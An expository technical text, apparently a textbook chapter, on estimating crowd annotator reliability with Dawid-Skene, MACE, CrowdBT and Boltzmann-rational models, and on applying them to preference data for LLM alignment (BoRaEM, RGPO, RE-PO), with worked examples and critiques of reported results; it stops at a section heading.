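Developers usually know neither the true labels nor the confusion matrices. They could calculate each matrix by counting if they knew the true labels, or find the probable true labels by Bayes' rule if they knew the matrices. The EM algorithm starts from a guess at the true labels, often the majority vote, and alternates between the two calculations.

The expectation step, or E-step, holds the class frequencies and confusion matrices fixed. For each item $i$, it calculates the probability $q_{ik}$ that the true label is $k$:

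$$q_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} \pi_m \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{m,\,y_{ij}}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave to item $i$, and the product covers only the raters who judged that item.

Zhao (2026), in *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)*, a university lecture, works through an example with three labels: positive, negative and neutral. The class frequencies are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. An expert, who is right 92% of the time, calls a text positive. A second rater calls it negative, but this rater reports "negative" at least half the time whatever the true label. A third rater, who picks labels at random, also says negative. For "positive", the E-step multiplies the class frequency by one entry from each rater's matrix:

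$$0.45 \times 0.92 \times 0.50 \times 0.33 = 0.0683$$

The same calculation gives 0.0032 for "negative" and 0.0016 for "neutral". Dividing each of the three products by their sum gives probabilities of about 93%, 4% and 2%. The random rater's entry is 0.33 in all three, so it cancels.

The maximization step, or M-step, holds those probabilities fixed and uses them as fractional counts to update the confusion matrices and class frequencies:

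$$\theta^{(j)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} q_{ik}}{\sum_{i} q_{ik}} \qquad\qquad \pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_{ik}$$

The sum in the first denominator covers the items that rater $j$ judged, and $N$ is the total number of items. In Zhao's example, five texts have probabilities of 0.10, 0.80, 0.93, 0.05 and 0.90 of being positive, so the expected number of positive texts is 2.78. The expert said "positive" for the second, third and fifth, whose probabilities add up to 2.63. The new estimate of how often the expert recognizes a positive text is therefore 2.63/2.78, or 0.95. The second rater said "negative" for the first four, whose probabilities add up to 1.88, so the estimated probability that this rater calls a positive text negative is 1.88/2.78, or 0.68.

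Zhao says that 5 to 20 rounds are typical, but weak raters can make the algorithm much slower. Suppose the raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 label an unlimited number of items, and the algorithm estimates one accuracy for each rater. Starting from the majority vote, the first estimates are 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76. The two weak raters look better than they are because each helps to form the majority. On items where they outvote the first rater, the next E-step gives the first rater a probability of only 0.31 of being right. That probability passes 0.5 in the sixth round and reaches 0.54 in the tenth. It approaches the correct value of 0.8, but near the end each round closes less than half a percent of the remaining gap.

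Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". Each round fits the ratings at least as well as the one before. However, the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit but a better solution exists elsewhere. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (2013), Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues ran the algorithm from 100 random starting points and kept the best result.

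### How agreement reveals accuracy

It is possible to estimate how accurate raters are without knowing any true labels. A short calculation for the two-label case shows where the information about accuracy comes from.

Code the labels as +1 and −1, and let $z$ be the true label. Let $c_j$ be +1 when rater $j$ is right and −1 when the rater is wrong, so that the reported label is $y_j = z\,c_j$. Multiplying two raters' labels removes the true label, because $z^2$ is always 1:

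$$y_1 y_2 = z^2 c_1 c_2 = c_1 c_2$$

A rater with accuracy $p_j$ has an average $c_j$ of $p_j - (1-p_j)$, or $2p_j - 1$. If the errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[y_1 y_2] = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

The left side is the share of items on which the two raters agree minus the share on which they disagree, so it depends only on the ratings. The factor $2p-1$ equals the $1-2\varepsilon$ by which symmetric noise shrinks a majority's lead.

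Two raters give one equation with two unknowns. An average product of 0.16 could come from accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, or from two raters who are both right 70% of the time. A third rater adds one unknown but two equations, and the three equations together have the solution

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[y_1 y_2]\;\mathbb{E}[y_1 y_3]}{\mathbb{E}[y_2 y_3]}$$

For accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the values of $2p-1$ are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The first rater's average product with each of the others is 0.16, and the average product of the other two is 0.04. The first rater therefore agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. Putting the products into the formula gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so the first rater's accuracy is 0.9. The same method gives 0.6 for the others.

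The formula gives an exact result only when the averages are exact. With $n$ shared items, the average product of two weak raters typically varies by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 400 items that is 0.05, which is larger than the true value of 0.04. Even with 10,000 items, the measured value could easily be 0.03 or 0.05, and the estimate of the first rater's accuracy would then be 0.96 or 0.86. More raters help because each one adds more pairs.

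The identity also assumes that each rater is equally accurate on both labels. If accuracy differs between the labels but the two true labels are equally common, developers can first subtract the product of the two raters' average labels from the average product of their labels. The result equals the product of the raters' $2p-1$ values, with each rater's $p$ averaged over the two true labels.

To estimate a rater's accuracy on each label separately, developers also need to know how often all three raters give each combination of labels. Three raters and two labels have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: one class frequency and two accuracies for each of the three raters. With only two raters, the data provide three numbers, too few for the five unknowns. *Learning From Crowdsourced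 Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that estimate confusion matrices directly from the label frequencies of pairs and triples of raters, without the EM algorithm, and notes that frequencies for triples take many more ratings to estimate accurately than those for pairs.

### What has to hold for the estimates to be right

The Dawid-Skene model works only if raters judge some of the same items. They don't all have to rate every item, but if a rater shares no items with others, their agreement can't be measured. The model therefore can't be used for comparison data with a single label per item unless developers collect additional ratings for at least some items. Zhao also advises against using it when each item has only one label.

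The Dawid-Skene model assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label. If two raters make the same mistakes, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, make this assumption for radiologists but concede that it is not true in general. Almost every radiologist recognizes an advanced cancer, for example, so their labels on cancer cases are correlated even given the true label.

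Raters must also be better than chance on the whole. As with symmetric noise, developers cannot confirm this from the ratings alone, because the formula above gives only the square of $2p_1-1$. With more than two labels, the confusion matrices are identifiable only up to a renaming of the true labels, because reordering the labels and the matrices' rows together fits the ratings equally well.

Developers can choose between these solutions in several ways. Swartz and colleagues require every rater to report the correct label more often than any particular wrong one. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) used about five gold items per label to decide which solution matched the real labels.

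The model can still use the labels of a single rater who is worse than chance if the other raters are reliable. With two labels, a rater who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, and the model in effect reverses the first rater's labels. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, call such raters adversarial and exclude them by restricting the range of the parameters.

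### Simpler models with fewer parameters

A full confusion matrix for four labels has 12 free entries. Estimating them all takes many ratings from each rater, including enough on items with each true label. Several later models reduce the number of free entries.

| Model | Free parameters per rater, two labels | Free parameters per rater, four labels | What can differ between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
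| One shared matrix | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| One-coin | 1 | 1 | Overall accuracy |
| Class-conditional | 2 | 4 | Accuracy on each true label |
| MACE | 2 | 4 | How often they try, and which labels they give when they don't |
| Dawid-Skene | 2 | 12 | The probability of every kind of confusion |

In the one-coin model, a rater has a single competence $p_j$, the probability of giving the correct label, and otherwise picks one of the wrong labels with equal probability. In the simpler spammer-hammer model, each rater is either a "hammer", who is always right, or a "spammer", who answers at random. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe GLAD, which adds item difficulty to the one-coin model.

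The two-coin model is the Dawid-Skene model with two labels, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". A rater's sensitivity $\alpha$ is the probability of reporting cancer when it is present, and the specificity $\beta$ is the probability of reporting no cancer when it is absent. These two numbers determine the rater's whole confusion matrix.

Raykar and colleagues showed that, in this model, each rater's vote has a weight equal to

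$$\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

A rater whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 has a weight of 4.4, and one with 0.6 for both has a weight of 0.8. If the sensitivity is 0.4 and the specificity 0.6, the weight is zero. Such a rater reports cancer 40% of the time whether or not it is present, so the report carries no information. Han and colleagues call all the combinations where sensitivity and specificity add up to one the "spam line".

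### Training a classifier along with the rater model

Raykar and colleagues wanted to train a program to recognize cancer in medical images. Only a biopsy could provide the true label, but biopsies are expensive, invasive and sometimes dangerous, so they used the opinions of several radiologists. They estimated the true labels and trained the program at the same time, rather than estimating the labels first and then training on them.

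Their model replaces the class frequency with the classifier's prediction $p_i$ for item $i$. If $a_i$ is the probability of the radiologists' labels when cancer is present, and $b_i$ the probability when it is absent, the E-step becomes

$$q_i = \frac{a_i\,p_i}{a_i\,p_i + b_i\,(1-p_i)}$$

The M-step updates each radiologist's sensitivity and specificity as before, and retrains the classifier on the probabilities $q_i$. If the training program accepts only definite labels, an image with $q_i = 0.8$ can appear ten times in the training data, eight times labeled as cancer and twice as no cancer.

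The classifier adds evidence from similar images to the raters' votes. If two radiologists disagree about an image, the classifier can make one label more probable, which in turn affects the estimates of the radiologists' reliability. Raykar and colleagues report that training the classifier and estimating the true labels jointly gave better results for both than doing one after the other. But a classifier that doesn't suit the data can distort the other estimates too, as Paun and colleagues warn about models that use features of the items.

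### MACE and raters who do not try

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, deals with crowdworkers who click quickly to earn more money. Hovy and colleagues assumed that, on each item, rater $j$ makes an effort with probability $\theta_j$ and then always gives the correct label. Otherwise the rater is spamming and picks label $l$ with probability $\xi_{jl}$, whatever the true label. Spammers can still be right by luck. The probability of reporting $l$ when the true label is $k$ is

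$$\theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[l = k] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jl}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[l=k]$ is 1 if the report is correct and 0 if not.

MACE assumes that raters who are trying make no mistakes. It cannot directly represent a careful rater who confuses "neutral" with "negative" but never with "positive", whereas a confusion matrix can. Hovy and colleagues accept that the assumption is unrealistic, but argue that a model with too many parameters can fit coincidences in the data.

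With only two labels, MACE is almost as flexible as the Dawid-Skene model. Its sensitivity and specificity always add up to $1+\theta_j$, and it can match any pair of values that add up to one or more. It is therefore the two-coin model without adversarial raters, except that it assumes the true labels are equally common. MACE and the Dawid-Skene model differ more with three or more labels.

Hovy and colleagues compared their estimates of $\theta_j$ with the share of items each rater got right. Across three datasets, the correlation was 0.90 or 0.91. Average agreement with other raters, a more common measure of quality, had correlations between 0.73 and 0.81. They used a version of MACE that assumes in advance that most raters try either nearly all the time or hardly ever. On the dataset where almost everyone was accurate, the version without that assumption had a correlation of only 0.44.

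### Priors and pooling for sparse ratings

The anaesthetists' ratings show what can go wrong when a model has many parameters and few data. The model had 63 unknowns (12 free entries in each of five confusion matrices, plus three free class frequencies) and only five ratings per unknown. Patient 36 received four ratings of 3 and three ratings of 4, yet the EM algorithm gave category 4 a probability of 1.00.

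This certainty comes from the ratings of the first anaesthetist, who gave a 4 to only two patients, 11 and 36. Once the algorithm has placed both in category 4, it estimates that this rater never gives a 4 to a patient in category 3. The probability of patient 36's ratings under category 3 then contains a factor of zero, so the algorithm rules out category 3 whatever the other raters reported.

Bayesian versions of the model avoid such zeros by starting from a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which parameter values are plausible. The default prior in Pullin and colleagues' software acts roughly like adding eight imaginary ratings for each rater and true label, 60% of them correct. Under this prior, the probability that patient 36 belongs to category 3 is 0.78. Swartz and colleagues tried several priors and got values from 0.60 to 0.98.

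But priors cannot always replace data. Patient 3 received three ratings of 1 and four of 2, and the probability of category 2 ranged from 0.43 to 0.89 depending on the prior and constraints that Swartz and colleagues chose.

Hierarchical models estimate the prior from the ratings. They assume that raters come from a common population, estimate that population's typical confusion matrix, and pull each rater's matrix towards it, most strongly for raters with few ratings. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it lies between estimating each rater's matrix separately and giving everyone the same one.

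### Comparisons with majority vote

When all raters are equally accurate on both labels and the labels are equally common, the Dawid-Skene model gives every vote the same weight and returns the majority label. It can improve on majority vote only if raters differ from one another or favour particular labels.

Zhao illustrates this with simulated ratings of 80 items by four raters, with three ratings per item. Zhao varied one rater's accuracy and kept that of the other three the same. When that rater was right 70% of the time, the Dawid-Skene model was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than majority vote. The gain rose to 7.6 points when the rater picked one of the three labels at random, and to 12.4 points when the rater was right only 10% of the time. The exact sizes are doubtful, because Zhao's count of the items on which the two methods disagreed implies a gain of 5 points with the random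 rater, not 7.6.

Paun and colleagues compared the models on real ratings of items that experts had also labeled. Three of the four datasets came from paid crowdworkers, who judged whether one sentence follows from another, how two events relate in time, and which meaning a word has in context. The fourth came from *Phrase Detectives*, an online game in which players decide, for example, whether a phrase introduces something new or refers to something already mentioned.

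| | Sentence inference | *Phrase Detectives* | Event timing | Word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 800 | 5,892 | 462 | 177 |
| Raters | 164 | 294 | 76 | 34 |
| Possible labels | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Majority vote | 90% | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| One shared matrix | 89% | 87% | 94% | 99% |
| Dawid-Skene | 92% | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | 93% | 89% | 94% | 99% |
| MACE | 93% | 93% | 94% | 99% |

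On two of the four datasets, the choice of method made almost no difference. Almost everyone who judged word meanings was right more than 95% of the time, which left little to correct. On sentence inference, the best models got about 24 more items right than majority vote. The ordinary Dawid-Skene model had a smaller gain, which was no longer statistically significant after Paun and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

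The model helped most with *Phrase Detectives*, where it halved the error rate. Some players had admitted to spamming, and nearly all of their answers were "new", the most common true label. Half of these players were right at least 55% of the time, so their accuracy alone would not have identified them as spammers. Their confusion matrices do, because every row is nearly the same. Such a rater's answer is about equally likely under every true label, so it has almost no effect on the model's result. Majority vote counts the answer in full, so it misses more of the items with rarer labels. Averaged over the four labels, majority vote correctly labeled 63% of the items with a given true label, and the Dawid-Skene model correctly labeled 87%.

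Pooling made the model worse on the same dataset, where a few excellent players had supplied most of the answers and many others were much less accurate. The hierarchical model treated all the players as one population and, as Paun and colleagues explain, lost some of the difference between the two groups. But pooling improved the model's predictions of unseen ratings from the paid crowdworkers, who were more alike. On word meanings, the ordinary Dawid-Skene model predicted unseen ratings less well than a model with a single matrix shared by all raters, which suggests that the ordinary model had fitted chance patterns.

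Simulated spammers can make these methods look better than they are. In simulations, Hovy and colleagues found that MACE needed fewer good raters than majority vote when the rest answered at random or always chose the first label. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods for finding spammers in ratings of subjective questions, and most were much better at detecting simulated spammers who answered at random than those who gave fixed answers. But the real spammers that the methods could reliably identify tended to give fixed answers, and most of the others gave labels that looked statistically like good raters' labels.

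## Rater competence in pairwise comparisons

In the anaesthetists' ratings, the true labels were degrees of fitness, so a confusion matrix could show that a rater often mistook category 3 for category 2. When raters compare two answers, the true label is either "left answer better" or "right answer better", depending on which side of the screen the better answer appears.

When pairwise comparisons are labelled "left" or "right", a rater's confusion matrix has two free entries: the rater's accuracy when the better answer is on the left, and the accuracy when it is on the right. If answers are placed at random, both groups have the same mix of topics, lengths and difficulty, so the two accuracies can differ only through position bias, the rater's tendency to favour one side. Raters who prefer long answers or know no physics are equally accurate in both cases, so they have the same kind of matrix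 as a rater who occasionally clicks the wrong button.

A rater who always clicks left is correct 100% of the time when the better answer is on the left and 0% of the time when it is on the right. With random placement, the average is 50%, so the labels are no more informative than coin flips. Training data usually records which answer was chosen and which was rejected, but not which side each was on. Without that information, position bias can't be detected, and each rater's confusion matrix reduces to a single accuracy.

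A single accuracy for each rater also implies the same chance of error on a close call as on an obvious choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, errors are more likely when the two answers' scores are closer, but all raters are treated alike. Models of rater competence in comparisons combine a score for each answer with a number for each rater's competence.

### Errors that persist and errors that vanish

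CrowdBT comes from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. It gives rater $s$ a competence $\eta_s$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the Bradley-Terry probability with that of the reversed order:

$$P(a \succ b \mid s) = \eta_s\,\sigma(r_a - r_b) + (1-\eta_s)\,\sigma(r_b - r_a)$$

This is the formula for symmetric noise, with a separate flip rate of $1-\eta_s$ for each rater. A competence $\eta_s$ of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, 0.5 gives coin flips, and 0 gives a rater who always reports the opposite of an honest judgement.

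The Boltzmann-rational model multiplies the gap by the competence instead:

$$P(a \succ b \mid s) = \sigma\big(\gamma_s\,(r_a - r_b)\big)$$

In this formula, a competence $\gamma_s$ of 1 gives the ordinary model, 0 gives coin flips and −1 gives reversed judgements. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) uses the same formula under the name HBTL. It builds on Thurstone's 1927 idea that a person compares two scores after random noise has been added to each. The noise is greater for a less competent rater, and it can hide a small gap between the scores but not a large one.

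The two models can give similar error rates when the answers' scores are close but very different rates when the scores are far apart. For example, a CrowdBT competence of 0.8 and a Boltzmann competence of 0.57 give the same error rate at a gap of one point. The table shows how often each rater would pick the lower-scoring answer.

| Gap between the scores | Ordinary Bradley-Terry rater | CrowdBT, competence 0.8 | Boltzmann-rational, competence 0.57 |
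|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 21% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 20% | 0.3% |

CrowdBT's error rate never falls below 20%, however bad the worse answer is. This describes a rater who clicks without reading or has misunderstood the instructions. The Boltzmann-rational model better describes a rater who tries but has trouble distinguishing answers of similar quality.

The choice of model affects how strongly a surprising label changes the reward model's scores. Suppose the rater in the last row picks an answer that the reward model scores ten points lower. CrowdBT readily attributes this label to a slip, so the label pushes the scores with a strength of only about 0.0001. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a slip is so unlikely that the label pushes with a strength of 0.57, nearly the maximum for this rater. One careless click on an obvious item can therefore distort the scores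 more under the Boltzmann-rational model.

The Boltzmann-rational model weights each vote in proportion to the rater's competence $\gamma_s$, because each label multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen answer by $e^{\gamma_s d}$, where $d$ is the gap between the two answers. If a rater with competence 1 prefers one answer and two raters with competence 0.4 prefer the other, the single rater outweighs them by 1 to 0.8.

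### The unknown scale of scores and competence

In the Boltzmann-rational model, scores and competence enter the probability only as a product. Doubling every score and halving every competence changes nothing:

$$\gamma_s\,(r_a - r_b) = \frac{\gamma_s}{2}\,(2r_a - 2r_b)$$

A rater with competence 1 and a gap of 2 produces the same data as a rater with competence 0.5 and a gap of 4. The ratings can show that one rater is twice as competent as another, but not how competent either is. Reversing the signs of all scores and competences also leaves the data unchanged, so developers must again assume that most raters are better than chance.

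CrowdBT can escape the problem of scale, but only if the data include clear cases. When the gap is very large, the share of labels for the better answer settles at $\eta_s$, which gives the competence directly. For small gaps, $\sigma(d)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + d/4$, and the formula becomes approximately

$$P(a \succ b \mid s) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}(2\eta_s - 1)(r_a - r_b)$$

This is a product again, so a dataset made up of close calls cannot separate careless raters from answers of nearly equal quality.

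Software can fix the scale of the scores by convention without changing the ranking. The scale does affect language model training, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers who fit rater competences along with a reward model therefore need to retune the penalty.

### Estimating both at once with BoRaEM

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fitted the Boltzmann-rational model without gold items in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. Their method, BoRaEM, is a version of the EM algorithm in which the hidden quantities are auxiliary random numbers, one per comparison, rather than true labels. Introducing these numbers replaces the logistic curve with a formula that is quadratic in the scores, so the best scores for given competences can be found by solving a system of linear equations. The best competences for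 given scores are given by a short formula.

Let $d_i$ be the score of the answer that the rater chose on comparison $i$ minus the score of the one that the rater rejected. The update for the rater's competence is

$$\gamma_s = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \kappa_i = \frac{\tanh(\gamma_s d_i/2)}{2\gamma_s d_i}$$

The right-hand formula uses the previous estimate of $\gamma_s$ and approaches 1/4 as the gap shrinks. The numerator of the update is positive for raters who mostly pick the higher-scoring answer, near zero for raters who choose at random or always click left, and negative for raters who mostly pick the lower-scoring one.

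Suppose a rater has judged four pairs with a gap of one point each and picked the better answer three times. Starting from the default competence of 0.8, the update gives 1.05, and further rounds approach 1.10, the value at which the model predicts 75% correct choices. But BoRaEM also assumes that competences lie near zero, which adds 1 to the sum in the update's denominator and lowers the result to 0.51. For a rater with 400 comparisons and the same success rate, the update would give 1.04, so the assumption matters mainly for raters with few labels. After each round, BoRaEM shifts the scores to an average of zero and rescales them to a fixed spread to set the scale by convention.

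Shejole and colleagues proved that every solution the update step can reach is within a bounded error of the best one for that step. The proof covers scores between −0.1 and 0.1, where even a fully competent rater would pick the better answer at most 55% of the time. The scores in their experiments are spread much more widely, so the evidence that the method works there is empirical.

The table gives the share of pairs that each method put in the right order in two sets of real comparisons. In one, 4,091 raters made 250,249 comparisons between 9,150 photographs of faces, judging which person was older. In the other, 624 raters made 11,763 comparisons of how hard 472 passages are to read. The true ages and reading levels were known.

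| Method | Face ages | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| CrowdBT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Modelling rater competence improved results on faces by 0.2 percentage points. The people who collected the data had already removed bad raters using gold items with large age gaps, and each photograph appears in about 55 comparisons, enough for many of the remaining errors to average out. BoRaEM's practical advantage over CrowdBT was speed, as it took 7 seconds and CrowdBT took 138. The passages left more room for improvement, and CrowdBT did best on them, gaining two points over Bradley-Terry. BoRaEM and HBTL use the same model of the rater and, as expected, their results are almost identical.

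The results changed when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data. Spammers made up as many as 44% of all raters. Some chose at random, some always favoured one side, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. BoRaEM and HBTL held up best, followed by CrowdBT, while plain Bradley-Terry lost a great deal of accuracy.

The arithmetic of symmetric noise explains the size of the effect. If 44% of labels come from raters who answer at random, the majority's lead shrinks to 56% of its former size, and Bradley-Terry needs about three times as much data. If those labels come from raters who report the opposite of their preference, the lead shrinks to 11%, and Bradley-Terry needs about 80 times as much. A model that can identify both kinds of rater can ignore the random labels and reverse the opposite ones. However, the tests on subjective ratings in the previous section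 showed that simulated spammers are easier to identify than real ones.

Estimating competence also requires data. In simulations without saboteurs, plain Bradley-Terry outperformed all the competence models when each rater made only about four comparisons.

### RGPO, which estimates reliability before training

The photographs are an easy case because the same face appears in many comparisons, so its score can be used to check everyone who judged it, even if no two raters saw the same pair. In preference data for language models, most answers appear in only one comparison, so any check on a rater must come from other people who judged the same pair, or from a model.

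*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which uses two datasets in which several people judged each pair for helpfulness. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, four ratings per pair and 227 raters, some of them experts in the subject. The HelpSteer2 disagreement collection has 11,824 pairs, with up to six ratings per pair.

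RGPO first reduces every rating to one of three labels: A is better, B is better, or tie. It then fits the Dawid-Skene model, with a three-by-three confusion matrix for each rater. The tie label lets the matrix capture more than position bias. For example, a rater who avoids taking sides has high entries in the column for ties.

Next, RGPO averages the three diagonal entries of each matrix to get a reliability score. On MultiPref the mean was 0.646, and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Guessing would give 0.33. These scores may understate raters' accuracy on clear pairs, because ties count for a third of the score. A rater who recognizes the better answer 85% of the time but recognizes only 20% of ties would get 0.63. Most raters who scored below 0.4 had rated very few pairs. Huang and colleagues write that the scores do not penalize raters for judging ambiguous pairs, but the model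 has no term for item difficulty that could prevent such a penalty.

The third step picks the most probable true label for each pair and discards the ties. The share of ties was 29% on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2, compared with 12% on both under an equally weighted vote. Under the fitted model, raters often choose a side even when the true label is a tie, so a divided vote is evidence of a tie.

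In the last step, RGPO trains with DPO but gives each pair a weight. It drops votes for a tie, weights the others by reliability, and calculates the share $P$ of the weight behind each answer. From these shares it computes a measure of agreement $s$, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, and converts it to the weight $w$:

$$s = 1 + \sum_{k \in \{A,B\}} P_k \log_2 P_k \qquad\qquad w = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s) + 1\big)$$

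Suppose three raters with reliabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 prefer A, and a fourth with a reliability of 0.5 prefers B. A's share of the total reliability is 1.9/2.4, or 0.79, which gives an agreement of 0.26 and a weight of 0.63. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair 0.50, so the clearest pairs count less than twice as much as the most disputed ones. Reliability makes little difference here, since the weight would be 0.59 if all four raters were equally reliable.

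Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested both on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In these benchmarks, a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. The table shows the win rates, with those on AlpacaEval 2 corrected for answer length.

| Data and model | Test | Before training | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
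| MultiPref, Llama | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| MultiPref, Llama | Arena-Hard | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | Arena-Hard | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | Arena-Hard | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
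| HelpSteer2, Qwen | Arena-Hard | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

RGPO beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by two or three points, but in two of the HelpSteer2 rows the model was still worse than before training. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. With Llama on HelpSteer2, SimPO alone reduced the Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back to 26.1%. In this case RGPO partly repaired a failed training run, so the result is weak evidence of how much it helps in ordinary ones.

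Huang and colleagues removed each step in turn to find out which one helps. They also tried a much simpler filter, which discarded the 4% of ratings that MultiPref's raters had marked as unsure or a guess. Both experiments used Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
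| Both (RGPO) | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Confidence filter | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from the estimated labels, and the weights alone have almost no effect. But estimating the labels also removes 19% of the training pairs as ties, so part of the gain may come from dropping disputed pairs, which can be done without knowing who the raters are. A fair test would discard the same number of pairs by vote count alone. Huang and colleagues also report that RGPO cuts training time by 19%, which they attribute to cleaner data and the weighting, but the smaller number of pairs accounts for the whole saving.

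Some of the differences are hardly larger than the effect of changing an arbitrary constant in the weight formula. When Huang and colleagues varied it, Arena-Hard results ranged from 44.3% to 46.6% with no clear trend. A language model judged the tests, so they show that training moved answers towards those the judge rates highly. Neither trained model has more than 8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only small add-on matrices instead of all the parameters.

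The public HelpSteer2 data do not identify the raters, so RGPO treats everyone who gave the first rating on a pair as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on for all six positions in the list. The estimated reliabilities of these positions range from 0.48 to 0.70, and ratings in some positions are systematically higher. The positions therefore differ in some way, but a developer cannot use the estimates to decide which people to trust or retrain.

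### The trained model as the second opinion

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which rules out RGPO. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, replaced the missing raters with the language model in training. They use the CrowdBT formula, but take the probability $p$ that the recorded choice is correct from the scores that DPO derives from the model. For a rater with competence $\eta$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label is right:

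$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

The method trains on the label with weight $w$ and on its opposite with weight $1-w$. It then moves its estimate of the rater's competence towards the average $w$ of that rater's labels. It repeats both steps for every small batch of data.

When a rater's competence is 0.9, a label that the model considers 90% likely gets a weight of 0.99, one at 10% gets 0.5, and one at 2% gets 0.16. The net push towards the recorded choice is $w - p$, the weight minus the model's probability for the label. This is positive whenever the competence is above one half, so a low weight does not reverse the training direction, contrary to what Cao and colleagues write. For the label at 2%, the push is 0.14, compared with 0.98 in ordinary DPO. RE-PO weakens suspicious labels, as Christiano and colleagues' fixed allowance for random responses did, but it also learns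 each rater's flip rate.

One label that RE-PO flagged shows why this can work. The prompt asked for a single number classifying a text about a South Korean film. Both answers gave the right number, but the one labeled as preferred went on to invent and misclassify more texts, while the rejected one added a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 4% probability that the label was correct.

Cao and colleagues treated all labels in a dataset without rater identities as the work of one rater. With their method, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5% for Mistral-7B, and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. With other starting competences or update speeds, the gain for Mistral was between 1.6 and 4.9 points instead of 7. On MultiPref, with a separate competence for each of the 227 raters, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points. It is unclear how much the rater identities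 contribute, since one shared competence helped about as much on the other dataset.

RE-PO is circular because it estimates raters' competence from their agreement with a model that it is training on their labels. Cao and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the raters' true competence if the model's probabilities are already correct. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make wrong labels look right, and they started from models that had already gone through post-training. To test the estimates, they added random errors to copies of a dataset, and RE-PO tracked the error rates closely. This test favoured the method because random errors give the model no consistent pattern to learn.

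A rater who chooses correctly can still lose estimated competence by disagreeing with the model. Suppose the model wrongly prefers the fluent answers in a set of physics comparisons and gives the correct choices a probability of only 10%. A physicist who always chooses correctly starts with an estimated competence of 0.9. If the model stays the same, full updates lower this estimate to 0.5, then 0.1, then 0.01. Once it is below one half, each of the physicist's corrections trains the model further towards its mistake. A layperson who starts at 0.9 and shares the model's preference for fluent answers rises to 0.99 after one update.

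The estimate of the physicist's competence can be too low even when the model disagrees with only some of their answers. If the model is right with 90% confidence on half of the physicist's comparisons and wrong with the same confidence on the other half, the estimate settles at 0.5, the same as for someone flipping a coin.

### Users who prefer the stronger model

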